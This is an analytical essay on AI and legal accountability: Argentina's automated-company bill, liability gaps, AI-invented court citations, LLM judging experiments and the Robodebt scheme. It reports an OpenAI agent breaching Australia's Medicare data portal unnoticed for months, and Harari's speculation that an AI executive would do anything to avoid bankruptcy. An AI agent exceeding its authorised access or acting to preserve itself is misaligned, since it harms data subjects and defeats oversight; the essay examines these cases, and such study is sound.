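Milei presented the idea in a Financial Times article on 3 June titled "Argentina Invites AI to Free Itself". CNA reported that he described firms in which AI agents or robots would "exercise independent judgment in unpredictable environments". Futurism quoted him as writing that human shareholders "may participate, but are not required". He also promised to leave AI unregulated and keep corporate taxes low.

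This goes much further than the draft. A company can own all the shares in another company, with or without AI, so Milei is right in the narrow sense that no human need be a direct shareholder. But Article 1 requires at least one human or legal person to contribute to the company, and an AI system is neither. An AI system could not be the administrator either. In this respect the draft follows existing Argentine law, which, according to El Cronista, has no concept of a company without persons, whether humans or legal persons that humans represent.

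Corporate lawyers told CNA in July that the bill was less revolutionary than advertised. Lawrence Cunningham, of the University of Delaware, thought it would be "too wild a first step to dispense with human agency entirely". Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped to write the bill, pointed out that some kinds of automated company already exist, such as supermarkets without cashiers.

The two versions probably differ because Milei wanted to attract investors. His spokesperson's office told CNA that the aim was to make Argentina attractive to automated companies, and that no firms or investments were committed yet. One lawyer in the province of Buenos Aires had received more than a dozen inquiries about the proposal. Still, the president's description matters as a sign of where the law could go. If several thousand companies came to find the requirement for a human administrator inconvenient,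 a one-sentence amendment could remove it.

### The bill in the Senate

Federico Sturzenegger, the minister of deregulation, defended the bill before the Senate's Committee on General Legislation on 24 June. He told senators that there was no reason to think the new companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The committee then set the bill aside for almost seven weeks, while a political scandal and a difficult bill on private property occupied the government's senators.

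When the committee met again on 11 August, the dispute was largely an old one about business and the state. Ricardo Nissen, a former head of the agency that supervises companies in Buenos Aires, said that the bill's main purpose was "that the businessman answers for nothing", according to La Nación's *Senado*. Matías Álvarez, the head of Argentina's financial intelligence unit, supported the bill because he expected that direct access to company records would make firms easier to trace. His support carries some weight because money laundering through anonymous companies is among the more realistic dangers, but he serves under the government that wrote the bill.

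At a further meeting on 19 August, officials from the provinces of La Pampa and La Rioja complained that the bill invaded powers that the constitution leaves to the provinces, as El Día reported in *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*. The provincial senate of Corrientes raised the same concern in its *Resolución Nº 14*. A competing bill in the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house, would also modernise company law, but it would require identifiable human beings to bear responsibility.

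The Senate committee was still considering the government's bill in late September, when El País published *Milei busca presentar a Argentina como un "campo de experimentación"*. It quoted Oscar Soria, co-founder of a think tank on governance and the environment, as saying that giving legal personality to an autonomous AI entity was irresponsible and perhaps the last idea humanity would have. His criticism applies more to Milei's own article than to the bill.

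Senators cannot vote on automated companies before 2027 unless President Milei adds the company law to the agenda for Congress's extraordinary sessions. The sessions run from 1 to 31 December, and Congress may take up only subjects that the president has listed, as El Litoral explained in *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira* (2026). The company law is not among the eleven subjects in Grupo La Provincia's *Extraordinarias* (2026). Milei added two more on 3 December, on a carbon market and investment incentives, according to Slucki (2026), in *Milei envió dos nuevos proyectos a extraordinarias con bajas impositivas*. So far, neither chamber has approved automated companies.

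### Harari against Milei

The historian Yuval Noah Harari answered Milei in the Financial Times on 8 June. He warned that non-human corporations could own assets, hire people, trade across borders and sue opponents, according to Letra P's *Javier Milei, las sociedades sin humanos y los peligros*. They could also give money to political campaigns that served their goals. Harari wrote of an AI chief executive that "it is unclear what kind of sanctions could keep it in check" (The Irish Times, *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought*, 2026). The threat of prison would not deter software, but Harari presumed that an AI executive would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, because it would be the equivalent of death.

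Ordinary companies already have all the powers on Harari's list. Argentina has allowed them to donate to election campaigns since 2019, and a human director can let an AI system choose the recipients. His objection is therefore partly to corporate power in general. AI adds to that power because a company without staff has nobody who might refuse an order or talk to a journalist, and it can pursue lawsuits and lobbying day and night at very little cost.

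Milei replied on 18 June in an official communiqué, the Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He mainly argued that legal personality lets an organisation hold assets of its own, which its victims can claim, and that this matters more if AI-run firms are riskier than others. He said these firms would face the same penalties as companies with human managers, and the state could seize their assets or dissolve them. He added that humans also cheat and look for loopholes, and that nobody proposed abolishing the corporation after the collapse of Enron, the American energy company that hid its debts.

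Milei is right that refusing legal status does not make AI agents go away. Software can already control a cryptocurrency account, and if it harms someone and nobody can find its owner, the victim has no one to sue. A registered company with a known administrator would be an improvement. But his argument depends on the company having assets. Article 30 lets members set its capital at any figure, and Article 14 does not require automated companies to carry insurance. If greater risks call for identifiable assets, the law should require these companies to have some.

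Milei also thought Harari had contradicted himself, arguing that an AI executive that would do anything to avoid bankruptcy has more to lose than a human one and should therefore stay strictly within the law. Both men were guessing, since AI systems may have no attitude to bankruptcy unless their designers or instructions provide one. Even if Milei guessed correctly, his conclusion holds only for a company with plenty to lose. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that parties who cannot pay for all the harm they cause have too little reason to be careful, because the loss beyond their assets falls on others. A firm that obeyed every rule while it was healthy might therefore take any gamble that could save it once it was close to insolvency.

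Harari and Milei were each partly right about the Dutch East India Company. Harari warned that Buenos Aires might become a new Batavia instead of a new Amsterdam. Milei answered that the Dutch company committed its worst abuses using powers a state had delegated to it, including an army, and that no Argentine company would have such powers. This difference is serious, but the Dutch state also failed to supervise a company that was too far away to watch. With an AI-run firm, the obstacle would be the number of decisions rather than distance, since officials may be unable to follow thousands of automated decisions an hour. The lawyer Pablo Serdán told Letra P that a state which has promised to keep out of AI is unlikely to hire the staff to try.

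Milei expected AI to make it cheaper to start a business, and so to produce many small firms instead of a few giants. This may happen, but a thousand small companies can have the same owner, and most might rent their AI agents from the same three or four developers.

### Who pays for a large loss?

Suppose a woman in Córdoba forms an automated company that manages warehouse cooling. She puts in $40,000, owns all the shares and is the administrator. One hot weekend, the company's AI agents switch off the cooling in several buildings to save electricity, and food worth $5 million spoils. The company has no insurance.

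Under the bill, the warehouse owners can claim against the company without proving that any employee was careless, because the company is liable for what its systems do. They receive at most $40,000 between them, less than one cent for each dollar they have lost. As a shareholder, the woman loses only her investment. A court could hold her personally liable if she had used the company to break the law or to defeat other people's rights. Article 3 does not require proof of bad intent, but it requires courts to use this power sparingly. A judge might hesitate to treat low capital as an abuse when the law lets the woman choose any amount.

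She faces more risk as administrator. If she had ignored the temperature alarms, she would have failed to supervise the system and would owe damages from her own savings. She would probably owe nothing if she had tested the software, set sensible limits and checked the alarms. The warehouse owners could also sue the developer of the AI agents, although the developer's contract may limit what it has to pay. The owners or their insurers would bear any remaining losses.

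If an ordinary Argentine company with $40,000 had caused the loss through a technician who switched off the cooling, the financial result would be much the same. The company would be liable for the technician's act and would run out of money. The shareholder would keep her house, and she would be liable as a director only if she had managed the company badly. Limited liability left the victims of small companies with this shortfall long before AI.

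Punishment differs more between the two companies. Spoiling someone's food by accident is not a crime in either case. But suppose the agents were told to increase sales and deceived customers about the cooling to win contracts. Fraud requires intention, so in the ordinary company, a salesman who told the same lie is guilty. In the automated company, the administrator may be guilty if she knew and let it continue. If she did not know, the result is what Serdán described as "the theft without the thief", in which nobody has committed the crime.

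The state can still act against the company, but its powers are weaker than Milei's reply suggests. Argentina holds companies themselves criminally liable only for certain kinds of offence, such as bribery. Under Article 17, a court can dissolve a lawful business for criminal activity only if crime has become its continuing and principal activity, so one large fraud would not be enough. Dissolution would also have little effect on a company that has no money left. If the company went bankrupt, its administrator could not run another for a year, although she could still own one.

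The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in 2004, when he argued that nobody can fairly blame the maker or user of a learning machine for conduct they could neither predict nor control. The Córdoba example has two gaps. The first is a lack of money to compensate victims, which a legislature could largely close by requiring insurance, as most countries do for cars. The second is that nobody deserves blame, which insurance doesn't change. Insurance may even make this second gap worse if a company can treat harm to the public as another expense and no manager has to fear a trial.

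A legislature could reduce the second gap by placing a stricter duty on a named person. For example, it could make the administrator prove that she supervised the system properly, instead of leaving victims to prove that she did not. Serdán favoured shifting the burden of proof to the company because victims cannot read its code. The European Union's new rules on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, go part of the way. They let a court presume that software was defective when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The danger of a strict duty is that a company may satisfy the law without giving anyone control. An administrator who supervises two hundred companies for a small fee from each may be there mainly to take the blame.

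### American states that refuse AI personality

Several American states appear to have taken the opposite course. Idaho denied personhood to AI in a 2022 law, and North Dakota did the same in 2023 by excluding AI from its legal definition of a person. In 2024, Utah banned government bodies in the state from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. All three laws are in force. They also cover animals and parts of nature, because legislators were reacting to campaigns for the rights of rivers and forests as well as to technology. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 also proposed barring AI systems from serving as directors or officers of a company.

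These laws conflict with Milei's article much more than with his bill. The bill gives legal personality to a company, as Idaho does, but not to the AI agents that work for it. A company in Boise with no employees and an AI system that makes its decisions could comply with Idaho's ban, provided that a human or another legal person owned it. Utah has combined its ban with a programme in which businesses can try out AI under adapted rules.

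There may also be a way around the bans. The American law professor Shawn Bayern argued in the 2010s that a person could form a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that binds it to follow an AI system's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no members. The AI system would have no legal personality, but it would control a company that did. Other scholars doubt that courts would allow this, and many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for some time. Yet the proposal shows that a rule concerning only an AI system's legal status can stop it from owning a house in its own name but not from controlling a company that owns one. Ohio's proposed ban on AI directors and Argentina's requirement for a human administrator come closer to addressing this problem, because they reserve a role in running the company for humans.

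Volker Türk's demand that identifiable humans remain responsible for AI systems would therefore rule out the companies in Milei's article, but perhaps not those in his bill. Much depends on whether the administrator has the time and knowledge to supervise. Human oversight of automated decisions in government raises the same difficulty.

### A break-in by an agent without legal status

Even when an AI agent belongs to an ordinary company, a government may not learn promptly what it has done. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published in November in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the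 incident "completely unacceptable".

Australian law is hard to apply to the event. It is a crime to gain unauthorised access to restricted data, but prosecutors must prove that a person intended the access and knew that it was unauthorised. OpenAI is a person in law, unlike its agent, but to convict a company of such an offence, prosecutors generally have to show that its board or senior managers authorised or tolerated the conduct, or that its culture encouraged it. The Privacy Act requires an organisation to report serious breaches of the personal information it holds, so the duty to report a break-in falls on the portal's owner, which may not know about it, rather than on the company whose agent got in.

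The legal philosopher Hans Lindahl calls conduct "a-legal" when it does not fit a legal order's division between legal and illegal, and so exposes that division's limits. The Medicare breach is close to a-legal. Everyone involved could see that someone should not have entered the portal, yet the offence was written for an intruder with a mind, and the duty to report was written for a victim who is the first to know.

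Making the agent a legal person would not have helped. Australia already had a rich, identifiable company to deal with, and a separate legal person with little money might only have protected OpenAI from claims. This is good evidence that AI agents don't need their own legal status for there to be accountability for what they do. But the delay until September shows that having a known, solvent company is not enough. A duty on developers to report such incidents within days would have done more for the people whose records Medicare keeps than any change in the agent's legal status.

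## Courts: invented citations and machine-written judgments

When a company and its victims disagree about who must pay, a court decides, and courts rely on named people even more than companies do. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign each document she files. By signing, she affirms that existing law supports her claims, or at least that they are not frivolous, and a judge can punish her if this is untrue (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025). People who represent themselves sign on the same terms. The judge has to hear both sides and, in most important rulings, give reasons. If the judge writes only "the claim fails", an appeal court can do very little to check the ruling, but if the judge adds "because nobody signed the contract", the appeal court can look for the signature.

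American and English courts also follow precedent, meaning earlier rulings by higher courts on similar questions. Lawyers therefore cite many past cases, and judges have usually been able to assume that the cases exist.

### Cases that never happened

Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, known as hallucinations. Legal citations are especially prone to this because they all have the same format, which a model can easily fill with names and numbers from no real case. In 2023, lawyers in an injury claim against the airline Avianca filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned them, they stood by the cases and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

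The French lawyer Damien Charlotin collects decisions like this one from around the world in *AI Hallucination Cases*. He generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. By 10 October 2026 he had collected 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and there were already 361 for 2026.

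The growth may have levelled off. Charlotin's total was 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 1,455 in mid-May. His list grew by about five cases a day both before May and afterwards. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reported that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of the year. But some decisions reach such lists late, so recent quarters may look better than they were. Canada shows no fall yet, with 104 decisions in 2025 and 146 by late September 2026, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026). None of these figures is an error rate, because nobody knows how many people use AI to write filings without making such mistakes.

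An invented case is fairly easy to catch, since a quick search shows that it does not exist. But Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reported that the company LawDistrict examined 3,609 errors and found that only 53 per cent were invented cases. Most of the others were real cases that the filing misdescribed or misquoted, and somebody has to read the opinion to find those errors. Specialist software does not remove the problem. In April 2026 a federal appeal court reprimanded a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a research tool sold to law firms, and whose brief attributed invented quotations to real cases. The court appointed a new lawyer for his client.

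Courts have mostly treated invented citations as bad lawyering, for which they already had penalties. In Maas's terms, this is a modest case of legal development. Vaquill AI counted professional sanctions in 116 of the 587 American cases that involved a lawyer. When courts ordered payment, the median was $3,000 and the largest sum about $110,000. Adam Feldman studied 100 recent American cases and found that lawyers who promptly admitted the error suffered serious consequences much less often, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *After the Hallucination* (2026). This may be partly because those lawyers had less to hide, but some judges have said that candour would have earned a lighter penalty.

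New rules have come more slowly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions one court system that now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered making lawyers certify their use of AI but decided against it. In November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were close to shelving the US judiciary's work on AI rules, partly because they could not agree on how to define AI. A duty to check citations avoids that problem because it applies whether a person or an AI wrote the brief.

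Public officials have made the same mistakes. The Guardian found at least 25 cases of AI-invented material in the courts of England and Wales in 2026, according to GSMinfo's *У британських судах знайшли десятки справ із вигаданими ШІ законами* (2026). The Crown Prosecution Service apologised to the High Court for two fake cases in extradition appeals. A police officer asked Microsoft Copilot to write a personal statement for a woman whose former husband had threatened her with a knife, and to make it harsh and emotional enough to move the judge. This may be worse than a fake citation, because nobody can check a database to find out what the woman would have said herself.

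### Two rulings from the summer of 2025

Judges have also issued rulings containing invented material. On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey published an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Neals (2025) later explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT to research it, against the rules of his chambers. Three weeks after that opinion, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in schools. His order named parties who had nothing to do with the case and quoted words that the law did not contain. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the order. Both judges said that their staff had published an early draft by mistake, before the usual review.

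They withdrew the rulings and changed their procedures. Neals put his ban on generative AI into writing. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, with a printed copy of each cited case attached. The Administrative Office had sent interim guidance to all federal judges on 31 July, warning them against delegating decisions to AI, recommending that they verify everything it produced, and reminding them that they were accountable for work done with its help. The courts declined to release the guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales has been more open, and published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* in October 2026.

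Wingate's replacement order had also cited a ruling that does not exist, as Stieber (2026) reported in *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use*. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit lifted a later injunction he had issued against the same law and gave the case to another judge, largely because it found his legal analysis poor. It also called the first order a "botch job", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026). Wingate had described the errors as clerical, but the appeal judges thought that an observer "might question the impartiality of the proceedings", as Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) quoted them. A party who loses under an order that misquotes the disputed law has reason to doubt that anyone considered her arguments.

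A law professor quoted in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) says that more than 60 per cent of federal judges have used AI at least once in their work. Presumably most have done so without harm.

### A language model hears an appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) of the University of Chicago asked a machine who should win a case, which Neals and Wingate did not say anyone had done. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn. The appeal was based on a real war crimes case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The case papers portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, and the lower court's decision either agreed or conflicted with precedent. With all four combinations, the researchers could measure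 the effect of each factor separately.

Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges much more than precedent did. GPT-4o responded more to precedent than to sympathy, as law students had in the earlier experiment. Posner and Saran tried to make the model behave more like a judge, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or telling it to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) reports that the model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but still dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

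A second paper by the same researchers, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a case about a passenger hurt in a friend's car. Each had to decide which state's law applied. Some versions of the case supplied a firm rule, such as applying the law of the place where the accident happened. Others supplied a looser standard, such as applying the law of the state most closely connected with the dispute. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

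*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that every model tested chose sentences closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. This is good evidence that the models are consistent, but it doesn't do much to show that their sentences are just, because a machine that gave everyone the average sentence would get a perfect score. Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) also cites a contrary paper by Jonathan Choi, which found that small changes in the wording of a legal question could change a model's answer.

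### Should a judge ignore sympathy?

Posner called GPT-4o a formalist, meaning a judge who follows the legal rules whatever she feels about the parties. Formalism makes rulings easier to predict, so people can plan their affairs and often settle disputes without a judge. A formalist also cannot go easy on a defendant because he reminds her of her son, so a defendant who is rude or foreign might have good reason to prefer GPT-4o to a human judge.

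Posner and Saran were more inclined to see a defect. The model resembled law students, and few people would want students as judges. Experienced judges may have learned that a rule can produce unforeseen injustice, and the law improves partly because some judges act on this. A judge who always followed precedent would have upheld school segregation in 1954, because an 1896 decision had allowed segregation, but the US Supreme Court ruled against it.

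The experiments cannot settle this, because they measured what influenced the judges, not whether the influence was wise. The war crimes case is weak evidence that it was, since the details that made the defendant likeable had no bearing on the legal question. In the car accident case, some of the judges' departures from the law were mistakes. But the model has been shown to work well only in cases where the researchers already knew the legally correct answer, and in the hardest appeals competent lawyers disagree about what that answer is.

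### Does a judgment need a human author?

In a lecture in April 2026, Posner objected that the reasons an AI system gives may not be what produced its decision. This is a serious problem for appeals, because a higher court can correct only the reasoning it is shown. Human judges have the same fault, since a judge swayed by a likeable defendant is unlikely to say so in her opinion.

In *Engineered Autopoiesis*, Markou (2026), a legal scholar at the University of Nottingham, objects to having computers resolve legal questions, even if they work perfectly. He thinks this would replace law with something else while keeping its vocabulary. He was answering *The Legal Singularity*, a 2023 book in which Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie look forward to a legal order where computers resolve practically any legal question instantly and justly. Aidid and Alarie's own models predict case outcomes in one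 area of American tax law with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

Markou argues that law depends on "structured friction", which includes time for argument, the giving of reasons, and rules that people can interpret in more than one way. Delay and uncertainty give a losing party the chance to persuade a court that an old rule does not fit her case, even though they look like waste. A model trained on past rulings can predict what courts would probably do, but he thinks it cannot change the meaning of an old case by applying it to new facts, as a judge does. He quotes Reuben Binns, who pointed out that a new precedent can overrule old ones, whereas a new piece of data is only added to the rest.

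This part of his argument is less persuasive for current language models than for the predictive models in the book. A lawyer can show a language model yesterday's ruling and tell it to follow that ruling instead of a thousand older ones. Markou's point about discretion is harder to answer. He thinks automation would leave human choices in the law but move them to the people who select the training data, set the thresholds and decide how to handle exceptions. A litigant can challenge a judge's interpretation in open court, but she may never find out who set a threshold.

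Markou does not quite show that a judge must be human, because he defines a "jurist" by function, as someone who keeps the law open to argument. A machine that gave good reasons and responded to objections might eventually meet that definition. The case for having humans write judgments also depends on accountability. The Fifth Circuit could take a case away from Judge Wingate and criticise him by name, and Congress can remove a judge for serious misconduct. A government could withdraw a faulty model, but the model would have no reputation or office to lose.

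A judge who uses AI can still be the author of a ruling. In the University of Belgrade Faculty of Law's *AI & Law*, the legal philosopher Julieta Rabanos asks how a text can be law if no intention lies behind it. One possible answer she gives is that the text takes on the intention of the person who uses it. Judges have long adopted their clerks' drafts in a similar way. But a judge can adopt only a draft she has read and agreed with, and her signature does not prove that she did either.

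### Litigants without a lawyer

Three-quarters of litigants in American courts have no lawyer, according to panellists at a Stanford conference in April 2026, and some judges handle more than 100 cases in a morning. A tenant's two-minute hearing before such a judge involves little structured friction, so Perlman's question about what AI is being compared with matters most here.

Markou accepts that courts are slow and expensive and that this hurts the people least able to bear it, but argues that the public has even less access to the contracts and purchasing decisions that shape legal software. That is a good reason not to let a company's software replace the judge, but it doesn't justify denying a tenant a chatbot that helps her write her defence.

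Such help is still risky. People without a lawyer account for 885 of the 1,492 American cases in Charlotin's database and 83 per cent of the Canadian decisions. Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court, said in August that their filings were better written than before but contained more invented references, which the courts have to check one by one. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford called it "a scandal that so many have been betrayed" by free or cheap AI tools (quoted in Willison, 2025). These figures don't measure how many people AI has helped, because a database of errors leaves out cases such as a tenant winning with a sound defence written by AI.

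AI may decide cases in private arbitration before it does so in public courts. The American Arbitration Association has built an AI platform that it says will decide cases much faster and more cheaply. It began with construction disputes that can be decided from documents, and a human arbitrator reviews each award. Two building firms might sensibly choose this over a year in court. But consumers and employees often agree to arbitration in small print they have not read, and American courts rarely overturn an award even if the arbitrator misunderstood the law. If AI arbitration were extended to their disputes, they would have little right of appeal against its decisions.

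### Whether courts can still correct themselves

A court depends above all on a judge who weighs the arguments and on lawyers who take responsibility for what they file. In American and English courts, AI assists judges but has not replaced them, although an overworked judge who signs whatever the software drafts would in practice have given up the role. Some lawyers have already filed AI drafts without checking them. A Louisiana lawyer learned that a draft written by Claude contained fabricated quotations, asked Claude to correct them, and filed the result without reading it. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported that the judge fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

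Courts are unusually good at catching mistakes because each side has an opponent who wants to find them. Defence lawyers, not the judges' own staff, pointed out the errors in both the CorMedix opinion and the Mississippi order. This protection largely disappears if the opponent has no lawyer or does not turn up, and it weakens if the opponent has too much to read. Brett Dixon, president of the Law Society of England and Wales, has complained that commercial AI produces 60 rambling pages where a lawyer using her own judgement would write three.

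Courts could give up AI fairly easily today. They still have experienced judges, reliable law reports and a working system of appeals, and Neals needed only a written policy to ban generative AI from his chambers. Giving it up would be much harder after a generation of clerks and junior lawyers had let software read their cases for them and lost skills, as Hartzog and Silbey predicted. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, has said AI may make lawyers less skilled and that his colleagues are increasingly worried about it. Caseloads could also make courts dependent on AI. Shlomo Klapper, who founded a legal AI company, expects cheaper legal services to lead to more lawsuits. If courts used AI to handle twice as many cases with the same number of judges, they could not switch it off without making people wait years for a hearing.

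## Welfare decisions without an official: Australia's Robodebt scheme

Most government decisions never come before a judge. When an office stops a student's grant or tells a pensioner that she owes money, people usually accept it because they can't afford to fight it or don't know how. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government largely removed officials from decisions about welfare debts. Under the scheme, which Australians called Robodebt, it demanded repayment of benefits from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. Refunds, cancelled debts and compensation have since come to about A$2.4 billion, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*.

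### How averaging created debts

Australian law tied each fortnight's benefit to what the recipient earned in that fortnight. Recipients declared their earnings to the Department of Human Services, while employers reported wages to the tax office, often as one figure for the whole year. A mismatch between the two records could mean that someone had been overpaid, but it could also have an innocent cause.

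Officials used to treat a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Each year they took the 20,000 or so files that looked most suspicious, read them, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for exact pay records. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to demand evidence, reported in July 2023 on the system that replaced this. According to its overview, in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), software compared the records, and a letter told the recipient to go online and explain any difference. If the recipient did not reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, treated the result as the recipient's income and calculated a debt.

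Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit with no earnings. She declares all of this correctly. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year, and the software divides it by 26.

| Part of the year | Actual earnings per fortnight | Averaged earnings per fortnight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 fortnights at work, no benefit | A$1,000 | A$500 |
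| 13 fortnights out of work, on benefit | A$0 | A$500 |
| Total for the year | A$13,000 | A$13,000 |

The total is right, but averaging has moved half of her wages into months when she earned nothing. Suppose that she can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and then loses 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar (the real rules were slightly more complicated). If she had earned the averaged A$500 a fortnight, her benefit would have been A$200 lower in each of the 13 fortnights. The software therefore calculates a debt of A$2,600, or A$2,860 with the 10 per cent penalty that the department added, even though she owes nothing.

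Averaging does no harm to someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people with steady full-time jobs seldom claim benefits. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, pointed out on the website Austaxpolicy that the method worked especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Averaging makes a student who works all summer and studies all winter look like someone with a part-time job all year.

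### Twenty thousand letters a week

The government planned 866,857 reviews covering three financial years. It expected the welfare package that included them to save A$1.7 billion over five years. After the online system opened fully in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files its officials had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

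Many of them never had a real chance to object. Some letters went to addresses that people had left years before. The department deliberately omitted the responsible team's phone number to push people online. It asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told recipients to keep payslips for only six months. Some people confirmed their employer's yearly total because it was correct, without any warning that the software would then spread it over the whole year. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so even a careful reader could not find the mistake.

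### Why it was unlawful and why it lasted

An averaged figure could not prove a debt, because the debt legally depended on what a person had earned in each fortnight. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, raised this problem in 2014, before the scheme began. In February 2015 ministers received a paper saying the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal prepared for Cabinet a few weeks later said no change was needed and avoided mentioning averaging.

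The bodies that should have stopped the scheme did very little to hinder it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, looked into it in 2017. He accepted the departments' assurances and reported that the system calculated debts accurately, and ministers then quoted him against their critics. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled debts in individual cases and explained that averaging alone was not evidence. The department corrected those cases without appealing and went on averaging other people's income. Nobody published decisions at that level, so other recipients could not use them. In 2018 a law firm also advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but nobody finalised the advice or acted on it.

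Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, officials recalculated the recipient's debt as zero in the hope of avoiding a ruling. They also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, who told them in September that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government settled the second case and accepted a court declaration that said the same. On 19 November 2019, the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts based solely on averaging.

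In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Estimates of the number affected are higher, perhaps because many of those who received a demand had not paid it. The Independent reported more than 440,000, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. Compensation has taken much longer. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says group members received about A$112 million in 2022 and that the Federal Court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026. Garbutt-Young reported in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the new money. Those who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than a decade after the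 first letters.

Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) announced in March 2026 that one official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that another, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It referred neither for prosecution because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. Senior people had received written warnings about exactly what went wrong, so the two officials escaped punishment for reasons that long predate learning machines, rather than through the kind of responsibility gap such machines may create.

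### A rule simple enough to check by hand

Robodebt was simple automation, not AI in the modern sense. Its central step was a division simple enough to do by hand. In a manual version in 2015, staff handled the cases and still raised debts from employers' figures when recipients did not reply, so having an official in the process was not enough to protect recipients. Before 2015, recipients had been safer because officials had the time and the duty to look for evidence.

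A Dutch scandal involved technology closer to modern AI. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits, and it continued its methods until 2019. From 2013 it used a self-learning risk model to choose which applications to check. *Xenophobic Machines*, a 2021 Amnesty International report, describes how the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. An official reviewed each chosen file but was not told why the model had chosen it. Parents who had made small mistakes often had to repay everything, which could mean tens of thousands of euros. Officials, not the model, required full repayment because of how they read the law, and the country's highest administrative court agreed with them until 2019. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

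Modern AI could do much of the work that the Australian department no longer wanted to pay for. A language model can read payslips, detect that a job ended in December, and write to the employer for the dates. If it did this reliably, the department would not need to average anyone's income. But its mistakes would be harder to find and stop. Averaging was wrong in the same way for everyone with irregular earnings, so a single court declaration was enough to end it. An AI system that weighs hundreds of details might be wrong about one woman because of her unusual job history and about her neighbour because of a badly scanned payslip, so a ruling in the woman's favour might not help her neighbour.

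### The right to a human decision

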